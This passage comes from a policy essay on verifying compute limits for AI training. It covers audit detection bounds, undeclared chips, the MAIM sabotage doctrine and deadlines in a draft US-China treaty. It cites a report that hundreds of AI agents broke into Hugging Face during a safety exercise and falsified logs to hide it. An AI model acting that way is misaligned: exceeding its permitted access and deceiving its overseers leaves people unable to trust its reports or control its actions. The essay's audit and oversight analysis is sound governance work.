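If the same percentages held for the ten thousand H100s, a power meter could miss at least 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The 5.9 percent bound is a share of the chips' peak capacity, so even that bound would allow about 4.5 × 10^24 undetected operations, three times as many as in the example's unexplained hours. These comparisons are rough because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and have not worked out a bound for a whole data center.

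Electrical measurements may be better at showing what kind of work is under way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings from a newer chip, the H200, as it trained models, answered queries and did work unrelated to AI. Some recordings include training hidden inside work declared as query-answering.

### Undeclared chips and better algorithms

Even a perfect audit of declared chips could not show whether undeclared ones exist. Inspectors faced the same limit in Iraq in 2002, when they could test the contents of its declaration but could not show that it was complete. Shavit proposes a directory of chip owners that begins at the factories, but acknowledges that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the security features his design needs.

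This gap could be large. If 1 percent of the million or so untraced chips that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate were H100s working together, they would match the whole audited site in the example. Reducing the unexplained share at that site from 5 to 1 percent would then make little difference. Their analysis also excludes consumer graphics chips.

A customer can also spread its work across declared chips at several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report each customer's total computing to the US government twice a year, based on billing and usage records. They think the companies would probably also have to share information, because no single provider could see the total.

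Better algorithms create a different problem by reducing the computing needed to reach a given capability. If the amount needed halves every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 8 × 10^23 in seven years, which would fit into the example's unexplained hours. Auditors could correctly report that nobody had broken the 10^26 limit while a rival built the system the limit was meant to prevent.

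Governments could keep lowering the limit, but audits would have to become more precise at the same pace. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed threshold can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

### A hurried audit in a crisis

Most of this equipment has to be in place before a suspicion arises. In a crisis, auditors would probably find no random snapshots on the chips and no trusted machine nearby. They could still ask the operator to hash and seal its logs, code and checkpoints on the first day. The sealed records would reveal little immediately, but they would make it harder for the operator to change its account, and the auditors could test them later with better methods.

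Inspectors could also interview staff, which Baker and colleagues consider unusually practical at short notice. They could re-run a few segments of the declared computing too, but without a trusted machine they would have to use the operator's computers under supervision and trust the results less.

Auditors would usually learn more from a failed re-run than from a successful one. A failure would show that something in the declaration was wrong, though the cause might be careless record-keeping. A success would show only that one declared job had taken place, and an operator hiding other work may still have run every job it declared.

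Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a site's operator has hidden a training run. If 90 percent of innocent sites and 60 percent of guilty ones would pass a hurried audit, a pass lowers that estimate only to 31 percent, while a failure raises it to 73 percent. If a mature audit would still pass 90 percent of innocent sites but only 20 percent of guilty ones, a pass would lower the estimate to 13 percent.

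Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt. That inference is reasonable if the operator accepted the procedure in advance and trusts the computer used for the audit, but much less so in a crisis, when even an innocent operator might refuse to load its best model onto a computer supplied by a rival.

Auditors could do more to prevent a forbidden run in the following weeks. Scher and Thiergart favor slowing the links between groups of chips (128 chips in their example). They think this would require physical access and monitoring but only minor changes to existing technology, and the operator would not have to show anyone its code. But the limits would come too late if the suspected run had already finished.

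## Questions, inspections and threats of force between AI rivals

No state has agreed to let a rival inspect its data centers or audit its computing to look for a secret training run. The United States and China have agreed only to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep talking. Two groups of writers have proposed ways to get inspectors in, one through the threat of sabotage and the other through a treaty with fixed deadlines.

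### Using the threat of sabotage to get inspectors in

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate the others or lose control of it. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project to build it before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

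In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a ladder of escalation that begins with spying and then moves to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run so that the model performs badly. Open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants come next, followed by physical strikes and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They want both sides to know the ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a wider war.

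In this scheme, a government can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so it need not rely on spies alone to decide whether an attack is justified. Inspections could help it avoid attacking a data center that only serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest using AI systems as inspectors, though they call the idea speculative. The AI would read the code on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model, whereas a human inspector might remember or leak other secrets. Both governments would have to trust the AI.

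### Objections to MAIM

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals will misread each other. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American officials might conclude that it was racing ahead. They might also miss a better algorithm that needed fewer chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model it had developed for much less than American companies were spending. Inspectors who counted chips could have missed the most important part of that advance.

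It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which he calls an "intelligence recursion". Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A state could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. A clarification request about automated research would then be hard to answer yes or no.

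*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a recursion might move too fast for a rival to notice and respond. MIRI, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, also finds the argument about inspection circular. A government is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to punish violations, but it can't make that threat credibly until it has detected a violation, and it needs inspections to do that. MIRI thinks the government could escape the circle only by threatening something else, such as assets unrelated to dangerous AI, and that the rival would resist such a threat as blackmail.

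Another objection is that sabotage may not do enough harm to deter a rival. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 and giving up is worth nothing. If sabotage succeeds 80 percent of the time and the victim loses only its program, racing is still worth 20 on average. To make racing unattractive, the attacker would have to inflict an additional loss of more than 25 whenever sabotage succeeded. For this reason, MIRI expects the threats to spread beyond AI projects and the risk of war to rise.

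Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They accept that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They add that threats can deter without precise red lines, noting that no rival has tested exactly which cyberattack would bring an American nuclear response. Even a state determined to race, they argue, would have to spend money protecting its data centers.

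Their answer on speed depends on forecasts of how long a recursion would take, and nobody has seen one. If it takes months, there is time for questions and inspections, but if it takes days there may be none. They only partly answer the circularity objection. They expect deterrence to begin with each state's own spying and develop into agreed verification, so the first threats, and perhaps the first attacks, would be based on the weakest evidence.

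They also say that a rival that still protects its data centers and rejects demands for transparency after milder attacks would give "ample confirmation" of its belligerence. But an innocent state would have good reason to do the same after several such attacks, so this reaction would be weak evidence of guilt, as Iran's refusals were after the bombing. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. By late 2026, that example was also evidence against the hope that attacks would lead to inspection.

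### A treaty with deadlines

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out the most explicit procedure for asking questions before using force. MIRI researchers wrote it to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require states to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility.

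A state with a concern about another would notify that state, the head of a new international agency and the agency's executive council. The suspected state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to clarify. If that did not settle the matter, the first state could ask the council for a challenge inspection. If the council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Both states would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

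If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". The draft treats these actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centers, as a last resort.

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published another version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which keeps the deadlines but changes who decides.

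| | Web draft | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Vote needed for a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Could the United States or China block an inspection of itself? | Not alone | Yes |
| Vote needed to find an attack unjustified | Majority | Consensus |

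Under the November version, the United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection of itself, so these inspections would in effect be voluntary. If one government used its veto, the other would have to decide what the refusal meant. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, which both drafts cite as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

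The November version partly makes up for this with routine inspection. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it started. But routine inspection wouldn't cover sites the host hadn't declared, which are the main reason to have challenge inspections.

### Testing the deadlines

Clarification takes five days and access another 24 hours, so the process takes six days even if the council votes instantly. A large cluster running at 40 percent utilization could pass the treaty's limit well before then.

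| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Computing done in six days, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 21% |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2.1 times |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 21 times |

If a forbidden training run starts when the question arrives, the clarification procedure is fast enough to stop it before it reaches the compute limit only if the cluster has fewer than about 4,900 H100s. A site with 100,000 could use five times that limit before its government had to acknowledge the question. A state can also request a challenge inspection without waiting for clarification, but a cluster of about 29,000 H100s could reach the limit within the 24 hours allowed for giving inspectors access.

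The treaty relies on monitoring to prevent forbidden runs at declared sites, so the deadlines matter most for hidden clusters. If those clusters are small, six days is reasonable. A state could also expel the monitors from a huge declared site and start a forbidden run the same day, but the expulsion would be a warning.

A developer could also pass the limit without building superintelligence. The drafters set it low because nobody knows how much computing would be dangerous. They estimate that developers used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both already in use. If the danger began at 10^26 FLOP, 100,000 H100s would have done only a fifth of that computing after six days.

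The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification. MIRI's researchers propose five because AI develops quickly, and think even that may be too long. A shorter deadline would make it harder to answer carefully, especially if officials had to examine records from several companies.

The 24-hour wait before access is a separate weakness. Officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but staff could still send a finished model out over the network. The 24-day wait in Iran's case mattered less where inspectors could look for uranium traces.

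One solution is to demand a pause first. The host could switch off the suspected chips within hours and take the full five days to explain what they had been used for. Both drafts already require chips at declared sites to be switched off if inspectors cannot verify their use. An innocent operator would lose several days of computing. A pause, like slower links between chips, would keep the operator's code secret but would come too late if the run had already finished. Outsiders would also need a way to confirm the pause, such as thermal images.

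### The exception for emergencies

Under both drafts, other measures should come before force "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The drafts list trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits clarification requests and inspections. The sanctions it includes could take months to have an effect. The drafters hope the deadlines are short enough for states to wait for a ruling, but acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

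Governments could easily come to use the exception for time-sensitive situations routinely, since one that sees a cluster able to pass the limit in seven hours can plausibly claim that the exception applies. The drafts also treat any unauthorized development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This avoids arguments about intent, but it means an unauthorized training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's could be the legal basis for an attack.

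A state may use force on "credible evidence" without the council's approval. It must publish a statement of what it is attacking and what would make it stop, but it can delay publication until security permits. The rival might therefore learn the terms of an ultimatum only after the first strike. The council would review the attack afterwards, but under the November version, an American or Chinese attacker could veto a finding against itself.

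A narrower exception could cover only clusters able to do a dangerous amount of computing in less than the six days the procedure takes. It would apply to clusters of more than about 4,900 H100s if the danger threshold is 10^24 FLOP, or more than about 490,000 if it is 10^26. The governments would have to agree on the threshold in advance, because in a crisis the state that wanted to strike would prefer the lower one.

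### What a question gives away

A clarification request can reveal how the asker learned of the problem. The danger is small if the evidence is a satellite photograph of a new substation, but much greater if it is a message from inside a laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. If a question repeated details from a stolen message, the company would know to look for the leak, and it might also suspect the asker of stealing its technology.

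The web draft promises to protect intelligence that states give to the agency. The November version also promises confidentiality, but it requires its technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. A third country that reported what it knew from a source inside an American laboratory could therefore expose that source to Washington. The same rule seems hard to reconcile with the promise to protect whistleblowers' identities.

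A government could hide its interest in one site by asking to inspect five. The rival would not know which site had raised suspicion, but the request would use a quarter of the annual inspection limit and might look like a search for military targets.

### Who answers for a private laboratory

Private companies do much of the most advanced AI work, and their governments may not know the answer to a rival's question. Both drafts make each state responsible for every company in its territory, so the government would have to find out within five days. If a company lied, its government could unknowingly give a false answer, so even a sincere denial would be poor evidence that no forbidden run had taken place.

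It may not even be obvious which government to ask. The November version describes a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. That version would hold all three governments responsible for stopping banned research, but only the country with the chips could let inspectors into the building.

An AI company may not know what its own systems have done. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a report that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. If AI agents attacked a foreign network in a similar way, a government could truthfully deny ordering the attack, and a company relying on the falsified logs could wrongly deny that its systems were involved.

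### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from both governments' statements, neither of which mentions inspections. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due in November.

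US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a US-China alert channel would let either government promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as a proposal on 12 November.

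Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, said both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. He suggested one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

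MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed agreement places secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs early, followed by joint tests of verification methods and then binding limits. The two governments could also use the channel for reporting incidents to request clarification. But answering an accusation is much harder than warning of an accident, because a government that can choose what to disclose in a warning may have to discuss a project it wants to keep secret when it is accused.
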